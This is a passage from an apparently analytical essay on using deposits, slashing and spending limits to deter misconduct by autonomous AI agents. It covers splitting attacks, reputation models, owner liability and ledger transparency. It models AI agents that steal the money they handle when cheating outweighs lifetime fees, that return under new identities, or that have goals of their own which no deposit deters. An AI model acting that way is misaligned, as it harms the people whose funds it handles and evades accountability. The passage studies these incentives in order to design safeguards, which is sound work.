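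One remedy is to charge an attacker only for the amount the attack required. The 200 ETH account would then lose 100, so leaving money in a second account would save nothing. But the formula that Chitra and colleagues analyse subtracts the surplus, here 100, from each attacking account's penalty. An attacker who splits the 200 ETH equally between two accounts and attacks with both therefore loses nothing. Taking the same fraction from every attacking account prevents this, but in some networks it makes it worthwhile again to keep some money in a separate account that doesn't attack. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both kinds of splitting.

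The proof concerns validators who use the same deposit to secure several services. For AI agents, a simpler precaution is to require a full deposit for each task. An owner with ten agents would then need ten deposits, each large enough to deter misconduct on its own task.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking agents' past conduct but notes that this requires a persistent identity, because an agent can otherwise return under a new identity. A deposit helps because new accounts have to pay it too.

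### When a larger deposit helps

A good reputation brings an agent more business, so it would lose more by cheating but could also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the agent's choice between stealing and staying honest. In the paper's baseline, an agent can steal 70 percent of the money it handles in a period or earn an honest fee of 6 percent. An agent that cheats pays a fixed cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

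If each period's income counts for 90 percent as much as the previous period's, a lifetime of fees is worth 60 percent of the money handled per period. That is less than the agent could steal, so cheating becomes more tempting as its business grows. By their formula for reputations that change very slowly, an agent with no deposit cheats once its business exceeds about 45 percent of the maximum. If locking up a deposit costs 3 percent per period, a deposit of 10 percent of the money handled is enough to keep the agent honest at every size.

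That cost determines how well a larger deposit works. Let a be the cost per period of locking up a dollar that the owner could have invested, and β the weight on the next period's income. An honest agent pays this cost every period, for a total of a/(1 − β), while a cheat loses the dollar once. A larger deposit therefore makes cheating less attractive at every level of business if

a < 1 − β

With β at 0.95, the dividing line is a holding cost of 5 percent per period. At 7.5 percent, keeping a dollar locked up costs the agent $1.50 over its life, more than losing the dollar would. At that rate, a larger deposit reduces the advantage of honesty for an agent with a lot of business.

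In the model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, at least when reputations change very slowly. Gatta and colleagues assume that the fee rate exceeds a. So if a is above 5 percent, the fee is too, and a lifetime of fees is worth more than all the money the agent handles in a period. That business is worth keeping even with an expensive deposit. If the deposit cost more to maintain than the fees brought in, honest work would lose money and a larger deposit might encourage cheating. Gatta and colleagues leave this "over-staking" case to future research.

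Larger deposits can also reduce the quality of honest work. An agent loses its deposit only for cheating, and a larger deposit makes extra business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to improve its reputation through good work. This differs from the earlier model of a manager's pay, in which effort rose with the manager's exposure. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, preferably in an asset that earns a return while locked up.

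They also find that an agent is generally more likely to cheat if it can keep its old identity with a damaged rating than if it has to start again. This is a reason to cancel a dishonest agent's whole record, provided building a new one is slow or expensive.

### Who loses the money

An autonomous agent doesn't need money to live on, so losing a deposit changes its behaviour only if its training or instructions lead it to protect the money. If it gives a dollar a fraction m of the weight that a profit-seeking owner would, the condition becomes G < mqS, where G includes anything else the agent pursues. If m is zero, no deposit is large enough to deter it. An agent that deletes files because it misunderstood an instruction hasn't weighed the penalty.

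In most designs the collateral belongs to a company or person, who can train, restrict and supervise the agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) directs penalties at the human owners, who may also lose the right to deploy new agents. Ruan and Zhang would trace every agent to a responsible person for the same reason. The owner then has the same kind of reason to pay for testing as the founder in the earlier examples.

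This works only for owners who can control their agents. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes spending limits, which don't require the agent to value money. Each agent's limit depends on its worst result in a set of safety tests, and it shrinks until someone tests the agent again. Such limits seem a better safeguard than deposits against an agent with goals of its own, but their reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

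Once a person or company bears the penalty, they can pass on the loss in the usual ways. The table again uses a deposit of 100, with an 80 percent chance of punishment and a gain of 20 per task.

| What the owner has done | Gain from misconduct | Owner's expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited their own money | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| Insured four-fifths of the deposit | 20 | 16 | No |
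| Borrowed the deposit from a lender who can claim nothing else | 20 | None | No |
| Borrowed it from a lender who can pursue the owner's other assets | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| Used one deposit for six tasks and cheated on all of them | 120 | 80 | No |

In the last case the owner would profit even if punishment were certain. Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, before a new task is accepted, the deposit cover the largest possible payout on that task as well as all open claims and tasks.

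A third party, called a surety, can also post the deposit. This protects the victim equally well, but the owner has a stake only if the surety can recover the money from them or charge them more after a breach. A surety that can do neither has good reason to inspect the agent before backing it, just as a company's insurer has good reason to inspect the company. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which combines the two approaches, an underwriter reviews the job and the agent's side may still have to lock up its own collateral.

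### What a public ledger shows

Outsiders can check an agent's deposit far more easily than an employee's shares. The blockchain shows how much is in escrow, what the promise was and whether the owner has paid out before, and it updates within seconds or minutes. A director of a listed American company has two business days to report a hedge, and most employees never have to report one.

Some offsetting positions are visible as well. Anyone could look up how many UMA tokens BornTooLate.eth held and how it voted. If an agent's owner shorted a token on an exchange that runs on the same blockchain, others could see that position too, and a smart contract could refuse the deposit because of it.

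But a blockchain identifies accounts rather than people, so the claim that three wallets had one owner remained an allegation. It also can't record what happens elsewhere. Deb and colleagues faced this problem when they worked out how much an attacker could gain, because exchanges might not disclose how much they pay out before a transaction is final. Their insurance market gives users a reason to reveal the amount, because anyone who understates it is underinsured. An owner who plans to profit from misconduct has no such reason to reveal a short position. If the owner shorts 300 of a company's shares through an ordinary stockbroker, the blockchain still shows a deposit of 100 but not the short position that could offset it.
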